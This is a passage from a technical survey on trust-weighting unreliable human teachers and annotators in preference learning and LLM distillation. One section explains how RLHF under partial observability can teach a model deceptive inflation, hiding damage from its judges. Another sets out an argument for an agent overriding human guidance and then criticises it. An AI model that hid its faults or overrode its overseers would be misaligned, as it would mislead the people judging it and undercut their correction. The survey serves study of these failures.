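The experiments used PEBBLE, the preference-learning algorithm on which TriTrust-PBRL builds, with four simulated teachers. PEBBLE picked a teacher for each question either at random or by highest β. It chose the questions in three ways. "Disagreement" favours pairs on which several reward networks disagree, "similarity" favours pairs of similar behaviours, and "hybrid" combines the two. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the final reward over five runs.

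| Teacher | Questions | Balancing a pole on a cart | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Disagreement | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Highest β | Disagreement | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Highest β | Similarity | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Highest β | Hybrid | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

In the walking task, asking the right teacher more than tripled the reward. The cart results are much noisier, and with five runs the difference there could be chance (p is about 0.13 in a t-test on the published figures). The differences between the ways of choosing questions are even smaller.

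Asking only about similar behaviours has another drawback. If nobody compares a southern route with a northern one, the robot can learn the best route in each wing without learning which of the two is better. Adding 10 to every northern reward would leave all its predictions unchanged. A chain of overlapping comparisons could link the wings, but at least one of them would have to be between a southern route and a northern one.

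Daniels-Koch and Freedman gave the algorithm the true β of every teacher on every question, so their results show what can be gained by knowing who is an expert at what. They leave estimating expertise to future work and report that their first attempts suggested it would be hard.

### Choosing whom to ask, and when

Always asking the best teacher is a poor rule if that teacher is expensive. Suppose one of two corridors is worth 1 more per trip than the other, and the robot can only guess which. An expert with β = 2 would pick the better corridor 88% of the time, which gains the robot 0.38 per trip over guessing. A novice with β = 0.2 would pick it 55% of the time, for a gain of 0.05 per trip. If asking the expert costs 3 and asking the novice costs 1, the expert is the better choice with 100 trips left. With five trips left, asking either one costs more than it gains.

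Freedman and colleagues model this trade-off as a *hidden utility bandit*. At each step the agent either takes an option, which gives a reward it cannot see, or asks a teacher, at a cost, which of two items is better. All the teachers share the same values and differ only in β and cost. Active Teacher Selection (ATS) keeps a probability for every possible set of rewards, simulates what might follow from each option or question, and takes the step with the highest expected total, so it asks only when an answer could change what it does later.

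In the main test, the agent recommended conferences to a student by asking three professors which types of paper were most relevant. Across 20 versions of the task with 25 runs each, ATS earned the most reward and learned the most accurate relevance scores. When the professor was chosen at random, the agent typically failed to find the best conference.

The professors were extreme cases, with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. The simpler methods in the comparison could ask only the middle one, who would pick the better of two options 10 points apart only 52.5% of the time. Part of ATS's advantage therefore came from having access to a more reliable professor.

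Freedman and colleagues also point out that a noisy teacher is sometimes more informative than an accurate one. A professor with β = 50 almost always prefers the better paper, whether it is better by 1 or by 2. A professor with β = 1 prefers it 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 88% when it is 2, so a few dozen answers reveal the size of the difference. But the noise has to be moderate. With β = 0.01, distinguishing two differences that are 2 points apart would take about 40,000 answers, but each run lasted only 1,000 steps.

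ATS requires each teacher's β, and the same paper shows how to estimate it. If several teachers answer the same question many times, each teacher's log-odds of choosing the better item are proportional to their β. Teachers who are right 88% and 55% of the time have log-odds of 2 and 0.2, so the first has ten times the β of the second. In a simulation with true β values of 1 and 0.01, the mean squared error was 0.061, a typical error of about 0.25. This is small enough to tell the two teachers apart but too large to measure the weaker one's β. The calculation also requires knowing which item is better.

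In a case study on COVID-19 vaccines, the "teachers" were symptom surveys, antigen tests and laboratory tests, and their β values came from published accuracy figures. ATS found the most effective vaccine with few tests. An agent that vaccinated at random and never tested earned slightly more reward because it paid for no tests, but it didn't find out which vaccine worked best.

### Estimating reliability from the judgements themselves

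Most preference data come without accuracy figures for the judges. Three recent methods estimate reliability anyway, and they attach the weight to different things.

In *Improving Reward Learning by Estimating Annotator Expertise*, Czempin and colleagues (2025) let the trust weight vary by annotator and situation. As Hosseini and colleagues describe the method, it learns a reward and a coefficient βᵢ(s) for each annotator together, from a fixed set of comparisons. The coefficient cannot be negative, so the method cannot treat anyone's preferences as reversed. It then uses a small set of trusted comparisons to choose which saved version of the model to keep. This is a useful check on whether the learned preferences point the right way, but a weaker check on their size, since doubling everyone's β in a situation and halving the reward differences there would give the same predictions.

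RAPL, by Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2025), estimates how reliable each judgement is and uses that estimate to weight the training of a language model's reward model. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes the same kind of adjustment, based on how well an annotator's answer is likely to match what they really value. In a test where annotators were likely to make mistakes, the resulting model gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained in the usual way.

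Such a weight can reverse what a model learns. Suppose annotators compare a correct answer with a longer, wrong one 100 times. In 20 cases the mistake is easy to spot, and they choose the correct answer 18 times. In the other 80 it is hard to spot, and they choose the correct answer only 24 times. Without weights, the model learns a reward for correctness of −0.32 from these 42 correct choices out of 100. With β = 1 for the easy cases and 0.1 for the hard ones, the reward becomes about +1.4. But setting the weights requires some knowledge of which cases are hard. Agreement among annotators wouldn't be enough to identify them, since 70% agree on the wrong answer in the hard cases.

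RE-PO, which Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collective Preference Optimization*, introduced under the name LCPO, does rely on agreement. It assumes that every comparison has one correct answer, the "collective preference", and gives each annotator k a probability ηₖ of reporting it. If the language model being trained currently gives probability p to the annotator's choice, the probability that the label is correct is

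w = pηₖ / (pηₖ + (1 − p)(1 − ηₖ))

For each label, the method trains the model towards that label with weight w and towards the opposite label with weight 1 − w. It then sets ηₖ to the average w of annotator k's labels and repeats.

At the start, the model's probability p for a label is near 0.5, so the label's weight w is close to the annotator's reliability. Later, the model's prediction has more influence on the weight. If an annotator's reliability is 0.8, a label's weight is 0.97 when p is 0.9 and 0.31 when p is 0.1. When w is below 0.5, the method trains the model mainly on the opposite of the annotator's label. For this annotator, that happens whenever p is below 0.2.

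Cao and colleagues added the method to four standard training algorithms and tested it on two language models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. It raised win rates by up to 7.0% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. For a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, the maximum gain is listed as 7.0% in the abstract and 5.4% in the introduction. Cao and colleagues also prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones, but only if the language model already gives the right probability for the collective preference in every comparison. In practice the model learns those probabilities from the same labels, much as DIIQN evaluated its demonstrator using values partly learned from that demonstrator.

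Two related methods also estimate how reliable each annotator is. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) introduces RGPO, which learns a table of error rates for each annotator, again by assuming a hidden true preference. *Efficient Bayesian Inference* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2025) presents BBQ, which rates generative models from people's comparisons and down-weights or removes unreliable raters. BBQ guarantees that the fit to the data never gets worse during training, but not that it correctly identifies which raters are reliable.

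| Method | What gets a weight | Evidence of reliability beyond the comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Czempin and colleagues | Each person in each situation | Trusted comparisons, used to choose the final model |
| RAPL | Each judgement | An estimate of how reliable the judgement is likely to be |
| RE-PO | Each person, and through them each label | None |
| RGPO | Each person, by type of error | None |
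| BBQ | Each person | None |

### Judges who see only part of what happened

Even an attentive and honest judge can give the wrong answer if part of the behaviour is out of sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what RLHF learns from such judges. They assume that a judge who sees an observation o imagines the histories that could have produced it and judges by their average value:

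value inferred from o = Σ (probability of history h, given o) × (true value of h)

The choice between two observations follows the usual formula, but uses inferred values instead of true ones. More labels make the reward model more accurate about the *inferred* values.

In a hypothetical example, the robot delivers fragile parcels and the judge watches through a camera in the hall. An intact parcel is worth 10 and a damaged one 0. When the box is closed, the judge assumes a 70% chance that the contents are intact. Opening the box in front of the camera subtracts 2 for lost time. Taping up a damaged box out of sight subtracts 1, and the judge notices only a delay.

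| What the robot does | True value | Value the judge infers |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers an intact parcel in a closed box | 10 | 7 |
| Opens the box to show that the parcel is intact | 8 | 8 |
| Delivers a parcel that is visibly damaged | 0 | 0 |
| Tapes up the damaged parcel so that it looks fine | −1 | 6 |

A robot trained on these judgements will learn to hide damage, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*. It will also learn to open every intact box, giving up 2 points of real value to look 1 point better. They call this *overjustification* and prove that, under their assumptions, RLHF can lead to either failure or both.

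Trust weights make this worse if they are based on judges' consistency or agreement. Ten careful judges watching through the same camera will all prefer the taped box, and with β = 2 each adds strong evidence for the wrong conclusion. A colleague who saw the robot taping the box would disagree with all ten, so a method like RE-PO would lower its estimate of that colleague's reliability and might reverse the colleague's label.

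Knowing what the judge can see and what the judge assumes helps the agent. In the example, if a damaged parcel is worth 0 and the chance that a parcel is intact is 70%, the robot could work back from an inferred value of 7 to a true value of 10 for an intact parcel. But Lang and colleagues show that some ambiguity can remain even then. If the judges never saw inside any box, their answers would fit values of 10 for an intact parcel and 0 for a damaged one, but also 7 for both, so the robot could not tell whether damage matters.

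People who compare texts have a similar problem, because they can read a whole text without being able to check its claims. According to *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, preference scores under-represent factual accuracy, and an assertive tone makes people notice fewer factual errors. The gap between preference and accuracy may widen as models take on work that their supervisors find hard to judge. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) simulates this situation with small models and people short of time.

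Methods designed for random mistakes can do badly when mistakes depend on particular features of the behaviour, as they would if judges always overlooked the same thing. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise In Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* tested mistakes of this kind, and in some settings the performance of a leading noise-robust method dropped significantly.

### When the dissenters are right about themselves

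So far, every judge has wanted the same thing. Now suppose that 20 of 100 visitors get migraines and prefer the dark corridor, like the lone dissenter in the previous section, while the other 80 prefer the bright one. A method designed to find one correct answer needs some way to account for the 20 who prefer the dark corridor.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that people hold different values, but treat this disagreement as "functionally equivalent to noise" for an algorithm that learns a single preference. Huang and colleagues likewise assume one true preference behind each comparison, even on controversial or subjective topics. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, object that assuming a single preference reduces disagreement to the majority's view. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) warns that a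 single reward model may disproportionately suppress minority preferences.

"Disproportionately" is accurate, as the RE-PO formulas show. Let everyone start with a reliability of 0.75, and let the model fit the weighted labels perfectly in each round. If the visitors answer only questions about light, this happens:

| Round | Model's probability that bright is better | Probability that a "dark" label is correct |
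|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.06 |

An unweighted model would settle at 0.80, which at least reflects how many people disagree. The weighted model is almost certain after four rounds and counts the minority's answers almost entirely as votes for the bright corridor.

The outcome depends on how people answer the other questions. If the same 20 visitors agree with everyone else on nine questions out of ten, their reliability stays high, and the model's probability on the tenth question returns to about 0.80. By the same calculation, they lose their influence if they disagree on half the questions. The method therefore discounts people most when their values differ from the majority's on many questions.

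Choosing whom to ask can have a similar effect before anyone gives a label. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of β could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, so an agent might rarely ask some groups. They suggest auditing the estimates for demographic bias and placing fairness constraints on how the agent distributes its questions.

### Can current methods tell an error from a difference in values?

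In principle, trust weights should apply to errors of fact and leave differences of value alone, as Freedman and colleagues hold. ATS assumes that all teachers have the same values, and they treat combining different values as a separate problem for social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Applying weights this way requires a method for telling whether a disagreement is about facts or values.

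PrefMoE looks like a candidate, because it is meant for annotators who judge by different criteria. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, replace the single reward model with four reward components and a router that decides how much each one counts. The reward of a behaviour i is

R(i) = g₁(i)R₁(i) + g₂(i)R₂(i) + g₃(i)R₃(i) + g₄(i)R₄(i)

where the weights g add up to 1. They trained it on real people's comparisons of simulated movements. In six running and hopping tasks it averaged 84.3, compared with 77.4 for the same model with one component and 67.3 for a version of RIME, which filters out suspicious labels. When the experimenters flipped a further 30% of the labels, PrefMoE kept 88% of its score and the one-component model kept 74%.

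However, the weights g depend only on the behaviour, not on who is judging it, so the formula gives each behaviour a single reward, as an ordinary reward model does. If one visitor prefers the bright corridor and another prefers the dark one, PrefMoE must make the same prediction for both, and the best it can do is 50%. The four components make the reward function more flexible, which may be why it predicts better, but they cannot represent two people with opposite preferences.

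Yuan and colleagues' best evidence that PrefMoE handles diversity comes from varying the number of annotators while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. PrefMoE was about as good as the one-component model with 10 annotators and clearly better with 100. But 100 people bring more kinds of mistakes as well as more kinds of values, and the test can't separate the two. In a supporting argument, they also say the one-component model did better in a medium-sized maze because people had less to disagree about there, but their results table shows PrefMoE scoring higher, 65.1 to 60.4.

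Other methods preserve differences between people's preferences. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, estimate each person's accuracy and group people by their apparent goals. In their tests everyone answered every question, which makes the groups much easier to find. Halpern and colleagues learn a set of reward functions in which the share that ranks each option first matches the share of people who prefer it. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, describes a model with a few basic reward functions and separate weights for each annotator. Learning a new person's weights takes only a few comparisons. An explicit vote can then combine the personal rankings.

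| Method | What it does with a consistent minority |
|---|---|
| RE-PO | Reduces its influence or reverses its answers if it disagrees often |
| PrefMoE | Averages its answers into one shared reward |
| *Crowd-PrefRL* | Can put it in a group of its own |
| Halpern and colleagues | Gives it a share of the reward functions that matches its size |
| *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* | Learns its members' own rewards and combines them with the others' |

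None of these methods would distinguish the visitors with migraines from a group of caretakers who still believe in the missing door, because both groups are small and consistent, and their members agree with each other. RE-PO would wrongly overrule the visitors, while the methods lower in the table would preserve the caretakers' mistake as if it were a value.

Personal rewards also make reliability harder to measure, because the ambiguity in Xing's model of attention applies to each person separately. Someone who chooses the dark corridor 55% of the time may care a lot about the choice but answer carelessly, or may just have a weak preference. When the robot adds up several people's rewards, it has to decide how much each person cares, and it may mistake careless people for indifferent ones.

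The robot might make more progress by asking about facts and values separately. It could ask the caretaker how many moves each corridor takes and whether anything else matters. Suppose the caretaker says the left takes 8 moves, the right takes 7, and only speed matters. The robot has measured 6 for the left, so it can correct the belief, keep the goal and conclude that the caretaker would want it to go left. A visitor with migraines might give the correct number of moves for both corridors and still choose the dark one, leaving no error to correct. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* takes a partly similar approach by having people explain their preferences in a dialogue.

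This works only for beliefs that someone can check, and people don't always know why they prefer something. An annotator who likes a confident answer may value the tone itself or take it as a sign of accuracy. To find out which, one could show the annotator a verified list of the answer's mistakes and ask again. If the preference disappears, it probably rested on a factual error.

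## How do language models weigh expert examples against their own attempts?

A program can often check a language model's answers in mathematics or programming, so the model's reward doesn't have to depend on people's preferences. The model can learn from its own attempts as well as from worked solutions by a stronger language model. The stronger model, or teacher, is the demonstrator here, and the model in training is the learner.

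A language model writes one *token* at a time, which is a word or part of a word, and its policy gives a probability to every possible next token. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is behavioural cloning for text. For each token in the teacher's solution, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the learner gave to that token. Training raises the token's score in proportion to 1 − p, so the push is largest where the learner would have written something else. Many of those differences are only stylistic, and removing them can overwrite useful behaviour.

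Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, on solutions by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy on a set of maths problems fell during the first few passes through the data, rose above its starting level, then slipped a little as the model overfitted. DeepSeek-R1's solutions averaged 6,132 tokens, while Qwen's own averaged 659 before training. After one pass, Qwen's answers averaged 9,966 tokens, longer than DeepSeek-R1's, and its score on AMC, a set of competition problems, fell from 43.8% to 42.5%.

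Reinforcement learning (RL) on the learner's own answers has a different weakness. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the learner writes several solutions to each problem and gets a reward of 1 for each correct one and 0 for each wrong one. The *advantage* of a solution is its reward minus the group's average (some versions also divide by the spread). Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely. If every attempt fails, all the advantages are 0 and the learner learns nothing from that problem. A learner that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries will find a correct solution in only 0.8% of groups of eight, so it faces much the same difficulty as the robot in the combination lock.

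### CHORD's two weights

CHORD, the method that Zhang and colleagues published in August 2025, trains on both kinds of data at once:

L = (1 − μ) · L(own attempts) + μ · L(teacher)

This is the same mixture as in DIIQN, except that μ is one number for the whole batch. In the CHORD-μ version, μ falls from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps of the maths experiments and then stays there. The usual approach, SFT followed by RL, is the special case in which μ drops from 1 to 0 in a single step. A constant μ worked less well than a falling one and never clearly outperformed RL alone.

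The schedule does not depend on the learner's performance. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried μ = max(0, τ − average reward), which phases the teacher out as the learner succeeds. They tested it on tool-use tasks, where a model has to call software functions correctly. A threshold τ of 0.5 gave a score of 78.1, but a threshold of 0.7 gave 75.6, below the 77.1 for RL with no teacher.

The second version, CHORD-φ, keeps μ at 0.1 and multiplies the loss on each of the teacher's tokens by

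φ = p(1 − p)

The weight is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and about 0.01 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. Tokens that the learner finds very likely or very unlikely therefore count for little. Zhang and colleagues chose this weighting after trying two simpler options. With no token weight, the learner's choices quickly became much more random. With a weight of p alone, they became too predictable, and the learner stopped exploring.

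In the maths experiments, the learner had 5,000 teacher solutions and 20,000 further problems for RL. In the tool-use experiments, a smaller Llama model had 500 teacher examples. AIME is another maths competition, and MMLU-Pro tests general reasoning.

| Training | AMC | AIME 2024 | MMLU-Pro | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 11.7 | 24.7 | 46.2 |
| SFT only, best version | 55.9 | 15.8 | 38.4 | 69.8 |
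| RL only | 52.1 | 13.2 | 45.8 | 77.1 |
| Best SFT, then RL | 58.4 | 17.1 | 51.3 | 76.1 |
| CHORD-μ | 60.8 | 18.1 | 43.3 | 77.6 |
| CHORD-φ | 62.5 | 18.2 | 56.2 | 78.5 |

The gains over SFT followed by RL are modest. AIME has 30 questions, so the 1.1-point difference there amounts to a third of a question, and the published table doesn't show the variation between runs. The MMLU-Pro result is more striking, because CHORD-φ improved at general reasoning from maths training, while CHORD-μ scored below RL alone.

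The exact formula seems to matter less than giving unlikely tokens little weight. In shorter maths runs, a weight that *favoured* unlikely tokens scored 34.4 on AMC, compared with 55.0 for RL alone and 59.7 for CHORD-φ. Training only on the 5% of teacher tokens where the learner was most uncertain scored 58.8 on AMC and beat CHORD-φ on AIME 2024 by 17.2 to 14.0.

### What the token weight measures

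The learner writes the teacher's token with probability p, and the variance of that yes-or-no event is p(1 − p). This variance corresponds roughly to A, the uncertainty in the agent's own estimate, in the benchmark formula A / (A + E + b²). Nothing in φ corresponds to the demonstrator's noise E or bias b.

Suppose the learner gives 7 and 8 a probability of 0.5 each as the next digit. The weight is 0.25 whichever digit the teacher writes and whichever is correct. If the learner is instead 99% sure of 7 and the answer is 8, a teacher who writes 8 gets a weight of about 0.01, the same as for an equally surprising mistake. The weight therefore measures the learner's uncertainty, but only if the learner's probabilities are sensible. A low probability can also mean that the teacher wrote "hence" where the learner would have written "so".

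Zhang and colleagues also tried a weaker teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, whose style was closer to the learner's. With this teacher, CHORD-φ scored 78.3 on tool use, almost the same as with DeepSeek-R1, and SFT followed by RL scored 77.7, up from 76.1. This is good evidence that a large difference in style can hurt performance more than a small difference in skill. But it is only weak evidence about teachers that are wrong, because the 72-billion-parameter teacher was still far larger than its 3-billion-parameter learner, and style and strength changed together.

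The half of CHORD's loss that rewards the learner's own attempts protects it from a wrong teacher. If the learner copies a mistake and then gets the answer wrong in its own attempts, the reward makes it less likely to repeat the mistake.

### LUFFY and the unlikely tokens

LUFFY, the method in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025), groups seven attempts by the learner with one solution by the teacher, DeepSeek-R1. If the teacher's solution and k of the learner's attempts are correct, the teacher's advantage is 1 − (k + 1)/8. This is 0.875 when the learner always fails, 0.125 when it succeeds six times, and 0 when it succeeds every time, so the teacher has more influence on problems where the learner needs more help.

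A wrong teacher solution would earn a reward of 0, so its advantage could never be positive. The experiments didn't test this safeguard, because before training, Yan and colleagues removed the solutions that an automatic checker marked as wrong.

LUFFY also changes how much individual tokens count. Without this step, the push on a teacher token would be proportional to p(1 − p), and the learner would mostly reinforce what it already tended to write. Yan and colleagues replace p in the objective with

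f(p) = p / (p + 0.1)

which changes the push to 0.1 · p(1 − p)/(p + 0.1)². The next table compares the push on a teacher token's score in the three methods, before CHORD multiplies it by μ and LUFFY by the advantage.

| Learner's probability p | SFT | CHORD-φ | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.081 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.069 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

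LUFFY makes its largest updates on expert tokens to which the learner gives a probability p of about 0.08, and CHORD-φ on those with a p of about 0.33. Yan and colleagues (LUFFY) think unlikely tokens may teach skills the learner lacks, while Zhang and colleagues (CHORD) think very unlikely ones may disrupt the skills it already has. Both may be right about their own learners, because LUFFY's main tests started from a base model with few settled habits, and CHORD's from models that already had a fixed way of answering.

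On six maths benchmarks, LUFFY averaged 50.1, compared with 45.5 for RL alone and 48.2 for SFT followed by RL. It also kept improving a Llama model on a set of hard problems where RL alone earned no reward.

### Faults in the comparison

Much of LUFFY's apparent advantage over the older recipe came from software bugs. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found that a bug in a widely used training library passed only the first part of each batch's gradients to the optimiser in some SFT runs. A second bug averaged the loss incorrectly. Fixing both raised the average score after SFT from 48.3 to 54.0 on one set of benchmarks.

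With the repairs, SFT followed by RL averaged 57.0 on LUFFY's six maths benchmarks, compared with LUFFY's published 50.1 and the 46.3 that Limozin and colleagues got when they reran it. A version with a tenth of the RL steps still reached 55.6 and used about half as much computation as LUFFY. With a Llama model, the repaired recipe scored 43.7 on five benchmarks, while LUFFY scored 14.4. So where the learner rarely finds a solution, plain imitation followed by RL worked much better than mixing the two.

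The same comparison is evidence against HPT, a simpler adaptive rule. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) describes HPT as imitating the teacher only on problems where the learner's average reward is below a threshold and using RL on the rest. With Llama, HPT scored highest of the five mixed methods, but only 21.5.

Limozin and colleagues didn't test CHORD, but they list it among the methods whose SFT baselines may need an audit. There is reason to audit it because Zhang and colleagues ran SFT with LLaMA-Factory, which had the averaging fault and, in some configurations, the more serious fault too. Their scores for SFT followed by RL may therefore be too low. The correction might be smaller for CHORD than for LUFFY, since CHORD had 5,000 teacher solutions to imitate and LUFFY had about 45,000. CHORD's lead over RL alone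 doesn't depend on the SFT software.

### Teachers that mislead

Several 2026 methods use the checked answer to determine when the learner should follow the teacher. They build on *on-policy distillation*, in which the learner writes the solution and the teacher rates every token of it. The rating is log(teacher's probability / learner's probability), so a token to which the teacher assigns probability 0.6 and the learner 0.3 is rated +0.69. Training makes tokens with positive ratings more likely and tokens with negative ratings less likely.

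Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, average these ratings over each solution. Their method, RA-OPD, keeps a correct solution only if the average is zero or positive, and a wrong one only if it is zero or negative. This raised an 8-billion-parameter learner's average score on seven maths benchmarks from 44.3 to 49.4. Two other learners gained about 5 points in maths, and one gained 4 points in programming.

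RA-OPD discarded 49% of the solutions in one setting and 68% in another. These shares largely reflect how often the learner was right, rather than how often the teacher misled it, because the ratings are negative on average by construction. Suppose two wordings are both correct, the learner uses each half the time, and the teacher prefers the first by 0.9 to 0.1. The ratings are +0.59 and −1.61, with an average of −0.51, although the teacher has made no mistake. Over a long solution, such differences nearly always add up to a negative total, and more than 92% of all solutions had a negative total. The filter therefore discards most correct solutions however good the teacher is.

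The discarded guidance also helped. When Gan and colleagues trained the learner only on the solutions that RA-OPD would discard, its score rose from 26.3 to 43.4, almost as high as with all the guidance. Filtering does improve results, but the discarded guidance is better called "less useful" than "misleading".

A teacher's sound advice can also hurt a learner who can't carry it out as well as the teacher. Suppose the learner finishes a proof 80% of the time if it starts with algebra and 30% of the time if it starts with geometry, while the teacher nearly always succeeds with geometry. If the learner imitates the teacher by choosing geometry 60% of the time instead of half the time, its success rate falls from 55% to 50%. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) analyses this mismatch, which also appears in the example of the caretaker's short cut down the stairs. It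 proposes scaling each correction according to the outcome and the size of the disagreement, instead of keeping or dropping whole solutions.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied the reverse case, a strong learner with a weak teacher, as an analogy for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels, used its predictions to label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels. They then measured how much of the gap this learner had closed between the small model and a large model trained on correct labels. If the small model scores 60, the large model trained on correct labels scores 90, and the learner scores 75, the learner has recovered 50% of the gap.

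The large models usually outperformed their teachers, but they also copied some of their mistakes. Burns and colleagues therefore added a *confidence loss*, which rewards the learner for sticking to its own answer. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) gives the formula as

L = (1 − γ) · CE(learner, weak label) + γ · CE(learner, learner's own answer)

CE is the cross-entropy, the same −log p loss as in SFT, and γ rises from 0 to a chosen maximum during training. If the learner and the weak label disagree on a yes-or-no question, the loss is lowest when the learner gives its own answer a probability of γ. The learner is therefore trained to switch to the weak label when γ is below one half, but it can keep its own answer when γ is above one half, whether or not that answer is right.

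The confidence loss raised the median share of the gap recovered across 22 language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the weakest teacher was paired with the strongest learner. It made small learners slightly worse, helped little when teacher and learner were close in ability, and lowered performance on some datasets. Burns and colleagues also warn that their set-up may be too easy, because the large models had already been trained on a lot of human text about these tasks, and because human mistakes may be easier for a model to imitate than a small model's mistakes.

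Later results are mixed. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found only a slight improvement from the confidence loss with the much smaller GPT-2 models. A theoretical analysis, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025), supports the idea that more confident learners generalise better from weak labels. But *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) shows that the learner may fail to improve on its teacher when the data contain misleading patterns, such as a background that usually appears with one kind of object.

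The best recent methods estimate where the weak teacher is wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether its answer is correct. They train the network on a benchmark with known answers, then use it to select the teacher's most trustworthy labels on a different benchmark. In general-knowledge tests, a 13-billion-parameter learner scored 73.8 without training, 74.7 with randomly chosen weak labels, 80.9 with the selected ones and 81.2 with correct labels. In maths, random weak labels recovered most of the possible gain, so selection added little. The trust scores became less accurate when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

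In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents at Anthropic. Two of the human researchers had spent a week tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and recovered at most 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days. One of their methods, which reached 78%, estimates the weak teacher's error rate for each example and uses the strong model's own prediction where that rate is high. Another, which reached 93%, searches inside the strong model for a direction that separates true from false. The search doesn't identify which end is "true", so the method picks the end that agrees with most of the weak labels. TriTrust-PBRL has the same sign problem and also resolves it by majority.

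The agents could submit predictions any number of times to a server that scored them against the true labels, so they had an outside check while choosing their methods. When Wen and colleagues tried the 78% method on a production-scale model, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

### When the teacher's answer is the only standard

Only some of these methods use evidence about whether the teacher is right.

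| Method | What sets the teacher's weight | Evidence about the teacher's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CHORD-μ | The training step | None |
| CHORD-φ | The learner's probability for each token | None |
| LUFFY | The teacher's reward compared with the learner's | Checked answers |
| RA-OPD | Whether the teacher's ratings fit the result | Checked answers |
| Trust functions | The teacher's internal activations | Known answers to similar tasks |
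| Confidence loss | A schedule and the learner's own answer | None |

LUFFY and RA-OPD need a way to check answers to run as designed. Trust functions can run without one if someone has correct answers to questions of the same kind. CHORD's weights and the confidence loss can run on any task, but when answers can't be checked, they lose the reward that would have corrected a copied mistake.

Zhang and colleagues tested CHORD on medical questions whose answers no program can check, using another language model as the judge. CHORD-φ scored 81.3, CHORD-μ 80.6 and RL alone 76.8. The token weight still seems to help a learner learn from a teacher's examples without disruption, as expected, since it never depended on checked answers. It is less clear whether the medical content improved, because the scores reflect the judge's preferences and the CHORD models' answers were about three times as long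 as the original model's.

The weak-to-strong experiments offer a more direct test because one of their tasks was to predict which chat response people would prefer. People's judgement is the standard for that task, as it is in the caretaker's remark about the corridors. Ordinary training on weak labels recovered only about 10% of the performance gap on that task. The best remedy Burns and colleagues found was extra training on unlabelled text, not the confidence loss.

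## When should an agent's own judgement override human guidance?

An agent that gives a person's guidance a low enough weight will sometimes do the opposite of what that person told it. The argument for allowing this is short:

1. People make mistakes when they guide an agent.
2. The agent can learn where they make them.
3. Giving their guidance less weight in those places improves the results.
4. A capable agent should therefore sometimes not do what people tell it.

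An agent needs an outside check to learn where people make mistakes, because behaviour alone can't separate a person's errors from their goals. There is good evidence that discounting mistakes improves results. DRoP, for example, scored higher after it had learned to ignore a random demonstrator and follow a skilled one. But in such experiments, the experimenters measure results with a reward that they chose and treat as correct by definition.

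The argument therefore also needs the agent's measure of success to be correct. The robot's reward counts moves, so turning right at the junction looks like a mistake. But suppose the left corridor runs past a room where the night staff sleep. Turning right is then better, for a reason the reward leaves out. More training won't help, because after a thousand trips the robot will have a very precise estimate that left is worth 14 and will give the caretaker almost no weight.

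An agent could instead infer the goal from what people do, but this has a similar problem. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that many plausible, small errors in the agent's model of human behaviour can spoil the inferred goal. Any realistic model of people will contain such errors.

### The off-switch game

One response is to make the agent unsure of its goal and let it treat human decisions as evidence about that goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when such a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off.

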